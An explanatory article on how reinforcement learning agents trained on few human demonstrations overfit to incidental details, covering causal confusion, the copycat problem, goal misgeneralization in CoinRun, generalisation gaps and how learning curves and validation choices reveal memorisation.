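# Overfitting to human demonstrations in reinforcement learning, and how saliency maps reveal it

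## What does it mean for an agent to memorise human demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers often give the program a head start by first training it to copy recordings of a person doing the task. If there are few recordings, the program can learn to reproduce the person's actions by relying on irrelevant details, such as a pattern of blocks in the background of a video game. It then plays well on the recorded levels but fails on others. This is called overfitting, which means that a model fits the particulars of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data.

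An agent is a program that receives an observation at each step (the pixels on the screen, say) and chooses an action, such as pressing the jump button. Its policy is the function that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is often zero and rises when something good happens. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single attempt at a level, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, but does not restrict which parts of the observation the policy uses.

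### Copying first, reward second

Trial and error works only if the agent sometimes reaches a reward by chance, and in many tasks it almost never does. In the building game Minecraft, a player already facing a tree must take the attack action 60 times in a row to gather one wooden log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a random policy would do this with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. When they trained an agent from scratch, on reward alone, to make a diamond pickaxe (a much longer task that starts with logs), it earned almost no reward.

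A demonstration gets round the problem. It is a recording of an expert's observations and actions on the task, and the expert may be a human or another program. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats them as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict what the demonstrator did. If the recording holds observations o₁, o₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

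−Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

a quantity that is small when the policy π_θ gives high probability to the actions in the recording. Reward appears nowhere in the formula, and neither do the demonstrator's reasons. Even so, the method can go a long way. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, entered a Minecraft contest with a policy cloned from human play and no reinforcement learning at all, and finished fifth among 40 participants.

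Agents are commonly trained to clone human behaviour first and then trained on reward. Baker and colleagues trained an agent to clone the players in about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, using a second network to infer which keys the players had pressed. They then trained it to clone players in videos of the early game, and finally trained it on reward. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

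Most projects have far less human play to copy. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) had a human play each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Their agent first trained on the recordings, using a copying objective and a reward-based one together, and then played for itself. Over the first million steps of play, it beat a comparable agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. Because the data set was so small, they also penalised large network weights to limit overfitting. Whether the reward phase corrects mistakes the agent learned in the copying phase is a separate question.

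### A pit and nine blocks

In a toy example of the danger, a human plays a platform game by running right and jumping at every pit. By coincidence, every recorded level has nine background block tiles above each pit and nowhere else. The blocks are scenery that nobody can stand on, and they don't affect where the pits are.

We can reduce the image to ten yes/no inputs, one for "pit ahead" and one for each of the nine blocks. This allows 2^10 = 1,024 different observations, but the recordings contain only two of them. Either all ten inputs are on and the human jumps, or all ten are off and the human runs on. The rules "jump at the pit" and "jump at the blocks" therefore both predict every recorded action.

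| Pit ahead | Nine blocks | In the recordings | Agent that jumps at pits | Agent that jumps at blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All present | Yes | Jumps | Jumps |
| No | None | Yes | Runs on | Runs on |
| Yes | None | No | Jumps | Runs into the pit |
| No | All present | No | Runs on | Jumps on flat ground |

The two rules differ only in the last two rows, which can occur only in a new level. More training on the same recordings cannot separate them, because both already predict the human's actions without error. Training tends to favour the rule that uses nine inputs, because nine inputs carrying the same signal tend to receive more total weight than a single input does.

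Real images have thousands of pixels rather than ten switches, so there is more room for such accidents. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game much like the toy one. The agent relied heavily on the on-screen timer, and clouds and background textures seemed to affect it too. A likely reason is that the scenery tracks progress, since it scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards. This agent learned from reward alone, so the weakness is not limited to agents that copy humans. The evidence came from saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each region of the input by how strongly it affects the agent's output. An early use of them, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), was to look for agents that "earn high rewards for the wrong reasons".

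The blocks are an incidental detail: a feature of the observation that predicts the demonstrator's action in the recordings but does not bear on the task. An agent has memorised that detail if its behaviour changes when the blocks change and the pit does not. Write p for the pit input and b for the pattern of blocks. A policy that makes no use of the blocks satisfies

π(jump | p, b) = π(jump | p, b′)

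for every pair of patterns b and b′. This is not quite enough for a general strategy, because an agent that jumps constantly satisfies it too. A general strategy must also do the task. It relies on the features that matter, here the pit, and so it still works when the incidental details change.

Both definitions depend on how the agent behaves when something changes, so applying them doesn't require looking inside the network. They also allow for degrees of memorisation. If an agent's probability of jumping at a pit falls from 0.99 to 0.6 when the blocks vanish, it has memorised something, even though it still clears the pit more often than not.

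Researchers also use "memorise" in a cruder sense, to mean storing a fixed series of moves. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents by reward on a single level of a simple Zelda-style game. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a maximum of 8 on that level, but on three of the four other levels that humans had designed, they scored below an agent that pressed buttons at random. Justesen and colleagues concluded that such agents "merely memorize certain action sequences". Storing a sequence is a different mechanism from relying on blocks, but both fail when something irrelevant to the task changes.

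### Other failures that look similar

An agent can fail on a new level without having memorised anything, and the remedies differ, so it pays to keep the cases apart.

An agent that fails on new levels may simply lack skill, in which case it does badly on the recorded levels too. Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation scored below the human demonstrator in all 42 of their games, and that in most games the network could not match all of the human's actions even on the recordings. They suggest that people may use information that the agent's observation does not contain. The Minecraft agents of Kanervisto and colleagues reliably gathered wood and turned it into a crafting table, but rarely put the table down, a step that players perform only a few times per game. Hard-coded crafting actions raised the scores of three such agents by 30%, 37% and 92%.

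The agent may also drift into situations that the demonstrator never met. A cloned policy makes a small error, which leads to a slightly unfamiliar observation, where another error is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's own observations, and an episode lasts T steps. The first error can come at any of the T steps, and the agent may then go wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as T²ε, compared with Tε if errors were independent. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1.

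In an experiment with *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program, not a human, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The agent trained to copy it sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, a situation the recordings did not cover, and often stayed stuck. More recordings of the same expert did not help. They also did not help in a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator, because the extra laps looked like the earlier ones and contained no recoveries from mistakes.

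Drift can occur on a level from the recordings, with every block in its place. An agent that has memorised the blocks does fine on that level, but on a new level it fails at the first pit without blocks, even though it stands exactly where the human would have stood. Kanervisto and colleagues list two known weaknesses of behavioural cloning: distributional shift, which covers this drift, and causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. The two can worsen each other, since an agent that jumps at stray blocks on flat ground soon lands somewhere unfamiliar.

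Finally, an agent can keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun with reward alone, then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) had the same result.

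This behaviour can be hard to detect from scores, because an agent moving right often bumps into the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

The CoinRun agent's error is not completely distinct from memorisation, because the right-hand end of the level coincided with the coin in training, much as the blocks coincide with the pit. But the CoinRun agent still copes with levels it has never seen, whereas the agent that follows the blocks falls into the pit.

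### Why the training levels cannot settle it

On the recorded levels, the agent that jumps at pits and the agent that jumps at blocks take the same actions at the same moments and earn the same return. A tester cannot tell them apart by any score from those levels, regardless of the number of episodes. Checking predictions on held-out frames from the same levels does not help either, because the blocks sit above the pits in those frames too.

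For a long time, researchers usually tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environment they had trained them in. Hester and colleagues scored their agents on the same Atari games that the human had played, and began each episode with up to 30 idle steps to vary the starting position. Their results are good evidence that demonstrations speed up learning, but don't show what the agents relied on. Minecraft is a harder test because it generates a new world each time.

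The usual measure of the difference is the generalisation gap: average performance on the training levels minus average performance on new levels from the same source. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels),

where R is the expected return, averaged over the levels in the set. The agent gets no further training on the test levels.

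Suppose each level of the platform game has one pit and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the end, and that the blocks sit above the pit in only half of the new levels. The agent that jumps at pits earns 1 on both the training levels and the new ones, so its gap is 0. The agent that jumps at blocks earns 1 on the training levels but averages 0.5 on the new ones, so its gap is 0.5.

The gap can persist even when agents train on thousands of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, again on reward alone, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. They found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and could still detect it at 16,000. A few recordings of human play cover far less variety, though the comparison is loose because the CoinRun agents had no demonstrator to copy.

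A small gap between training and test scores doesn't by itself show that an agent generalises well. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy will probably have a gap of 0, because it does equally badly everywhere, and that the gap is always 0 when the training and test levels are identical. They recommend using the gap to supplement the score on new levels, not to replace it.

Testing an agent on new levels from the same source can miss a habit that works in all of them. If the designer of the platform game puts nine blocks above every pit in every level, an agent that follows the blocks will show no gap between the training levels and new ones. Similarly, the coin in ordinary CoinRun is at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco and colleagues exposed their agent's habit only by moving the coin.

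## Why can an irrelevant detail predict what the human did?

An irrelevant detail can predict the demonstrator's actions for two reasons. It may appear alongside something relevant in the recorded levels, as the nine blocks appear alongside the pits. Or it may result from what the demonstrator was already doing, as a car's brake light comes on when the driver brakes.

Relying on the blocks is an example of observational overfitting, in which an agent depends on parts of the observation that vary between levels while the underlying task stays the same. The brake light is a case of causal confusion, also called causal misidentification. More recordings of the same levels can reduce causal confusion, but they don't reduce reliance on the blocks.

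### What levels share and what they don't

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the *Sonic* example, has a simple model of how scenery comes to carry information. At each moment the game has an underlying state s, such as the positions of the character and the pits. The agent does not receive s itself. In a level labelled θ it receives the observation

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

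The function f produces features that look the same in every level, g_θ produces features specific to level θ, and h combines them into one image. In the platform game, f(s) would be the character and the pit, and g_θ(s) would be the background. The rules of the game are the same in every level, and only the picture changes.

Because g_θ takes the state as its input, the background within one level can carry as much information about the state as the relevant features do, so an agent can act perfectly there by using the background alone. In the next level g_θ is different, and what the agent learned about the old background no longer applies. A policy that doesn't use g_θ earns the same return in every level, so in this model any difference in return between levels must come from reliance on the background.

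### Ten weights

The toy game shows how training divides the credit between the pit and the blocks. Take a very simple policy: multiply each of the ten inputs (1 if on, 0 if off) by a weight, add up the results, and jump if the total is above 0.5. Training aims for a total of 1 where the human jumped and 0 where the human ran on. There is no bias term, meaning no constant that the policy adds regardless of the inputs, so the total on empty ground is 0 from the start. That leaves one condition, which comes from the pits:

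w_pit + w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉ = 1.

A policy reproduces the human's actions without error whenever its weights for the pit and the nine blocks add up to 1. Infinitely many sets of weights do this. For example, the pit can have a weight of 1 and the blocks 0, or the pit can have 0 and each block 1/9.

Which weights the agent ends up with depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The squared error at a pit is (w_pit + w₁ + … + w₉ − 1)², and its derivative is 2(w_pit + w₁ + … + w₉ − 1) for every one of the ten weights. So if they all start at zero, they rise equally and stop when they add up to 1. Each weight is then 0.1, and the nine block weights add up to 0.9.

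In a new level, a pit without blocks gives a total of 0.1, so the agent runs into it. Nine blocks without a pit give 0.9, so the agent jumps on flat ground. The agent learned to jump at the blocks without any fault in training, because the blocks supply nine inputs and the pit supplies only one.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the general case of this result. When many linear policies fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. This happens because every update is a multiple of some training observation, so the weights are always a combination of those observations. In the toy game, the only observation that isn't all zeros is a row of ten ones, so every input gets the same weight.

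A penalty on large weights, like the one Hester and colleagues used, does not help here. It adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the error, where λ sets the penalty's strength. That sum is 1² = 1 for the policy that uses only the pit and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the policy that spreads its weight evenly. The penalty is therefore ten times larger for the general strategy than for the one that mostly follows the blocks.

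With λ = 0.1, minimising the squared error at a pit plus the penalty gives each input a weight of 1/(10 + λ), or about 0.099. Nine blocks without a pit then score 0.89, and the agent still jumps. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that, with a small penalty, gradient descent from any starting point ends up close to the smallest-norm solution, at a distance at most proportional to λ.

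The strength of the inputs matters as well as their number. In the smallest-norm solution, each input contributes in proportion to the square of its strength, so a pit input of 3 instead of 1 would contribute as much as all nine blocks together. These exact figures don't carry over to deep networks, which are not linear, but the calculation gives a reason to expect trouble when the irrelevant part of an image is large and vivid and the relevant part is small.

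### The same problem when actions have consequences

Unlike the toy policy's isolated decisions, an agent's actions affect what happens next. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* therefore analyses the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The policy trains directly on the cost, with no demonstrator.

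The observation stacks two linear views of the state. One is W_c s, where the matrix W_c is the same in every level, and the other is W_θ s, where W_θ is random and differs between levels. Both matrices preserve everything in s, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ equal the identity matrix. The action is a = Ko, where K is the matrix that training adjusts. Suppose the best action for an agent that could see the state directly is Ps. Then in a single level the policy

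K = [ αPW_cᵀ , (1 − α)PW_θᵀ ]

is optimal for every value of α, because it outputs αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps. The number α has the same role as the pit's weight in the toy game. Only α = 1 works in every level.

A one-step version shows which α training selects. The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀ and lands in s₁ = s₀ + a₀, at a cost of ½‖s₁‖². The best action is −s₀, so this is the same problem as cloning, with squared error, a demonstrator who always plays −s₀. If W is the stacked matrix of W_c and W_θ, the gradient is

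(I + KW)Wᵀ.

Because of the factor Wᵀ on the right, each update changes K only in directions that the training observations span. W_c and W_θ always appear together in those directions, so gradient descent can't increase the weight on one without increasing the weight on the other. Starting from zero in a single level, it gives each half the weight. With m levels whose backgrounds don't overlap, the shared part receives m/(m + 1) of the full weight and each level's own background receives 1/(m + 1). The two add up to 1 in every training level, but only the shared part is useful in a new level.

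Networks normally start from random weights rather than zero, which adds a second error. Training doesn't change the initial weights in directions that no training observation occupies, and these weights may affect the network's output on a new level. The one-step analysis gives a formula for the expected loss from these weights. With 10 state dimensions and 1,000 background dimensions, the loss falls by only a third between one training level and ten, from about 1.5 to 1.0 in relative units, and reaches about 0.02 after a hundred levels.

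A weight penalty shrinks leftover weights that the data don't support. When the training levels have different backgrounds, it also favours what the levels share, because one set of weights then works for all of them. Consistent with this, weight penalties narrowed the generalisation gap in the experiments on the full control problem, especially when applied to the policy's first layer. They fail in the toy game because every recorded level has the same nine blocks.

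In the full many-step problem, the gap also grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would about double it. This growth was measured rather than proved, and it does not appear in the one-step formula. The suggested explanation is that the many-step problem has a non-convex objective, which lets training settle on worse solutions.

### How many levels it takes

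Suppose each recorded level in the platform game marks its pits with nine tiles of a unique design, so that each level adds nine inputs that no other level has. The smallest-norm policy that fits m such levels gives the pit a weight of m/(m + 9). In a new level with unfamiliar tiles, the pit is the only input with a trained weight, so the total weight is also m/(m + 9).

| Recorded levels | Total at a pit with unfamiliar tiles | Does the agent jump? |
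|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | No |
| 9 | 0.50 | No, it is exactly at the threshold |
| 27 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 81 | 0.90 | Yes |

All of these agents play the recorded levels perfectly. The agent trained on three recordings, about as many as some of the Atari games had, fails at the first new pit.

Coincidences are also more likely when there are few recordings. If 1,000 background details each have an even chance of matching the pits in any given level, about 125 of them will match in all of the first three levels, but only about one will match in all of the first ten. This is probably the main reason that a few demonstrations are so much riskier than many, as long as the the larger set comes from different levels.

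In the original toy game, recording more levels doesn't change the learned weights, because two hundred levels with nine blocks above every pit impose the same single condition on the weights as one level does. A single pit without blocks would add the condition w_pit = 1, and the smallest-norm solution would then give the blocks zero weight.

Even when such exceptions exist, training may be slow to use them. If one in ten recorded pits has no blocks, an agent can fit the data perfectly only by ignoring the blocks. But gradient descent takes about a hundred times longer to separate the pit from the blocks than to learn to jump when both are present. An engineer who stops training early could easily end up with an agent that relies on the blocks.

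Networks also differ in how many levels they can memorise. In a test without a demonstrator, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* showed the policy only the level-specific part of the observation, so it could do well only by memorising. NatureCNN, a small image network, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. Another network, IMPALA, managed two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even two. The larger version's result goes against the common assumption that more parameters mean more memorisation. NatureCNN has more than enough capacity to memorise a few recorded demonstrations.

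The same thing happens with human teachers and physical robots. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a person who teaches a robot arm to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. They found that robots using existing imitation methods could learn to focus on the bowl and could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

Dai and colleagues explain this with the ten-weight argument in matrix form. If W* holds the weights the human has in mind, and V is any matrix that maps every recorded observation to zero, then W* + V fits the recordings just as well. They conclude that no number of demonstrations will fix this while the correlation lasts. Strictly, the argument requires the cup and the bowl to be perfectly correlated. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, more data will contain more exceptions to it.

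Imperfect correlations still cause failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. The tests always used white, the colour more common with horizontal pulls. An analysis traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%.

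### The brake light

The demonstrator's own actions can also produce the irrelevant detail, unlike the scenery in the earlier examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by imitating a human. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A drives worse despite having more information, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

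The light is an effect of braking, so it may seem odd that it can predict braking. It can because braking lasts for many frames. A driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking now, and the light shows that the driver was braking a moment ago. The arrows of cause and effect run like this:

- past state and action → brake light now
- past state and action → pedestrian still ahead → driver brakes now

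de Haan and colleagues call the past state and action a confounder, which is a common cause that makes two things correlated even though neither causes the other. They write it as Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], where X is the state, A is the expert's action and t is the time step. Zᵗ influences everything in the current state, including parts that the expert ignores, and those parts can then correlate with the expert's current action.

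Intervening on a variable shows whether it causes an action or only correlates with it. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would carry on as before. In the notation of causal inference, p(brake | light on) is high, but p(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, where "do" means that an outsider sets the value. de Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can correctly predict the expert's action under every intervention only if it has the right causal graph, meaning that it correctly identifies which variables directly cause that action.

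Statistics on the recordings alone may not reveal those arrows. A standard test is to check whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the past is known. This test fails when the past fully determines the present state, because the present state then adds no information about the action. de Haan and colleagues tried the test on recordings of a trained program (not a human) playing MountainCar, a simple task in which a weak car must climb a hill. Before they accounted for the past, the irrelevant variable shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, and the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707. Afterwards all three shared less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out all of them as causes.

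### Why the harm appears only when the imitator acts

On the recordings, the brake-light rule is almost always right. It fails only at the start and end of each stop, when the driver has just pressed or released the brake and the light has not yet changed. The same is true of the recordings the engineers set aside for testing, because a human was driving in those too.

On the road, the imitator's own actions control the light. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, model A does not brake, so the light stays off and A doesn't brake in the next frame either. Likewise, if A brakes by mistake, the light comes on and A keeps braking. The recordings show a pedestrian ahead with the light off only briefly at each stop, because the human always braked at once.

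The agent's actions affect the brake light but can't move the blocks, so an agent that follows the blocks fails only when someone gives it a different level. An agent that follows the brake light can fail even on the road where the human made the recordings.

### Copying the previous action

Removing the brake light doesn't solve the problem if the agent can work out the previous action another way. Many agents receive several recent frames because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. Two consecutive frames usually reveal what the driver did between them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the result the copycat problem, in which the imitator learns to repeat the previous action instead of choosing the next one.

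One example is a car at a red light. The driver holds the brake until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every frame right except the one where the driver switches pedals. When that policy drives, it never switches, so the car stays at the light.

The same problem occurs in the platform game. Suppose a recorded level lasts 300 frames, and the human holds the jump button for ten frames at each of three pits. The action changes only six times, so repeating the previous action is correct on 294 frames, or 98%. An agent that always repeats its previous action starts off running and falls into the first pit.

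Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal past actions. To check, they trained clones to imitate experts in six simulated robot tasks, giving each clone two frames of history. They then trained a separate network to predict the next action of each expert and clone from its previous nine actions. The clone was easier to predict than the expert in all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Clones that were especially predictable also tended to earn less reward, and some clones of a simulated running robot never started to move.

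Wen and colleagues point out that adding history improves predictions on held-out recordings of the expert even as the reward falls, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that even where history improves an agent's performance, copying can make the improvement smaller than it should be. The effect can also be partial. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat car that meets a pedestrian brakes late or not at all.

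Speed can have the same effect as the brake light. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned a program that drove expertly in a simulated town. A car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so their clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The clones stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. The researchers couldn't simply hide the speed, because a driver needs it to decide when to accelerate or brake. So a trace of past behaviour, unlike the blocks, may be relevant to the task, and the problem is that the agent relies on it too much.

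### Would more recordings help?

For the brake light and the previous action, more recordings can help in principle. Each time the human starts to brake, there is a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light still off. In that frame, the rule "brake for pedestrians" correctly predicts what the human does, and "brake when the light is on" does not. The recordings can therefore be used to tell the two rules apart, which is not true for the pit and the blocks.

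Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) go further in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* and deny that the brake-light problem is about causes at all. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the imitator could observe all the relevant variables, so strictly there was no confounder. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs in training and in use, which grows as the agent's errors change what it observes. Cloning recovers the expert's policy exactly if the imitator observes everything, the demonstrations cover every situation, the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to represent that policy.

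They also show how much coverage helps. If the imitator visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, the number of mistakes grows at most as TCε, instead of the T²ε of Ross and colleagues' worst case. In the earlier example of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, C = 5 lowers the bound from 10 mistakes to 0.5. If the imitator reaches a situation the expert never visited, C is infinite and only the T²ε bound applies.

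The objection seems right about the brake light, but few projects meet its conditions. Twelve recordings with one stop each contain only about twelve frames in which a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. A network can memorise those frames without learning anything about pedestrians. Having few demonstrations therefore makes causal confusion worse, because they contain too little evidence against the wrong rule to force the network to learn the right one.

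Recording more of the same driving increases the number of these frames but not their share of the data, so they still have little influence on the average error. De Haan and colleagues found that imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as imitators without it, or never did. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance in unfamiliar conditions could even fall as they added demonstrations. They attribute this to ordinary driving accumulating faster than rare events.

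Where something really is hidden from the imitator, no amount of data is enough for plain cloning. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of a program that learns to set airline prices from past prices. The human experts know about seasons and events that the data leave out, so the program can at best infer these from the history. Prices also move with operating costs that the experts didn't know when they set their profit margins. Because costs at nearby times are related, the price history helps to predict them, and a clone reproduces their effect as if it were part of the experts' policy. In symbols, the clone learns

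π_h(h) + E[u | h],

where h is the history, π_h(h) is the best available imitation of the expert, and E[u | h] is the expected effect of the hidden costs given that history. The second term is not zero in general, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review the known cases in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and call them "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also add a new case. A large robot model proposes an action a_b, a human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and performs a_h instead, and a small network learns the correction a_h − a_b. If a_b is also one of the network's inputs, the network can produce the −a_b part by copying that input with its sign reversed. It then only has to learn a_h, the operator's entire action.

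Guo and colleagues prove that training the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, and they stress that no amount of data removes the shortcut. With enough data, though, a clone of the operator would be a good policy. The shortcut is harmful because a small network has to learn a whole task from a few takeovers.

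## What do learning curves reveal about memorisation?

A learning curve plots an agent's performance against its training time or the amount of data it has. Comparing curves from different levels can reveal memorisation. An agent that jumps at blocks and one that jumps at pits score the same on the recorded levels, so no single curve can distinguish them, but they behave differently wherever blocks and pits don't appear together.

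### Six curves to compare

Six curves are useful. In the first three, "error" means how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions.

- error on the frames the policy trained on
- error on other frames from the same recordings
- error on whole recordings from other levels
- return when the agent plays the training levels
- return when it plays new levels
- return against the number of demonstrations, which takes the most work because every point requires a newly trained agent

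If an agent follows the blocks, its error falls on all frames from the training levels but stays higher on recordings from other levels. Its return rises on the training levels but stays low on new ones. Justesen and colleagues found the same split in the returns of Zelda agents trained on reward. After training on four levels, the agents averaged between 6.95 and 8.17 on those levels and 1.91 on a fifth.

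### Why a random sample of frames leaks

Validation data is data kept out of training, and the validation loss is the training objective computed on it. The easiest way to get validation data is to set aside a random tenth of the frames, but 99% of those frames will have a training frame directly before or after them. At 30 frames per second, neighbouring frames look almost the same. The policy can therefore do well on a held-out frame by reproducing what it learned for the neighbour, which is known as leakage.

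In the platform level from the previous section, for example, copying the previous frame's action is right about 98% of the time, without any information about the pits.

The similarity of neighbouring frames was a problem in Kanervisto and colleagues' recordings of human Minecraft play. Their program read the frames in order, and the training loss rose and fell as it did so. When they drew frames at random from a pool of 500,000 instead of 10,000, the standard deviation of the loss late in training fell from 0.1136 to 0.0281.

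Holding out whole recordings prevents this kind of leakage. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) set aside 25 complete demonstrations, and the scoring program will not run if any of them appears in a model's training set. However, the held-out recordings must come from other levels to expose an agent that follows the blocks.

Even on those recordings, the average error can be low for an agent that would fail the level. The human in the platform level holds the jump button for 30 of the 300 frames. An agent that relies on blocks to decide when to jump never jumps in a new level without them, so it matches the human on 270 frames, or 90%, but would fall into the first pit. Plotting the error near the pits separately helps show this failure.

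### Matching patterns to causes

| Likely cause | Error on recordings | Return | What else could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Low on training frames, high on whole recordings left out of training | Low on new levels, and still rising as demonstrations are added | Demonstrators who act inconsistently |
| Memorised details | Low on all recordings of the training levels, higher on other levels | High on training levels, low on new ones | New levels that are simply harder |
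| Causal confusion | Low on all recordings | Low even on training levels, and higher when the agent loses an input | Drift |
| Drift into unfamiliar situations | Low on all recordings | Good early in an episode, then worse | Causal confusion |

Causal confusion and drift are the hardest to separate, because both show low error and poor play, and each can cause the other. Retraining the agent without a suspect input helps tell them apart. If error and return both rise, the agent was relying too much on that input.

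Too little data and memorised details often occur together, since a few recordings usually cover only a few levels. An engineer can tell them apart by adding more recordings of the same levels, which should help an agent that lacks data but make no difference to one that follows memorised details such as the blocks. To check whether the new levels are just harder, the engineer can train a second agent on recordings of those levels and see how well it plays them.

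Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how success rates changed with the number of demonstrations, which a person recorded by remotely controlling simulated robot arms. Policies trained on 40, 100 and 200 demonstrations lifted a cube in 96.7%, 100% and 100% of attempts. On a harder task, in which two arms move a hammer between containers, the success rates were 6.7%, 44.0% and 71.3%. The hammer curve was still rising at 200, so more demonstrations would probably have helped. But the tests only moved the objects within the same scene, so neither curve can show whether the policies relied on the scenery.

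### Lower error and less reward

De Haan and colleagues showed that an agent can predict the demonstrator's actions better and still play worse. They tested this on MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They used programs they had trained on reward as demonstrators, instead of humans.

For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. In MountainCar and Hopper, the other policy received random noise instead, so both had the same number of inputs.

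All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out data from the demonstrator. When they played the games, the policies given the previous action generally earned less reward than those without it. In Pong, the version with the symbol had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing by validation loss would have meant picking the worse agent.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers planted the symbol themselves. De Haan and colleagues therefore also reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The extra input in that experiment was the car's own recent positions, which an engineer might well include.

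| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the held-out driving better but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so the exact ratio is unreliable.

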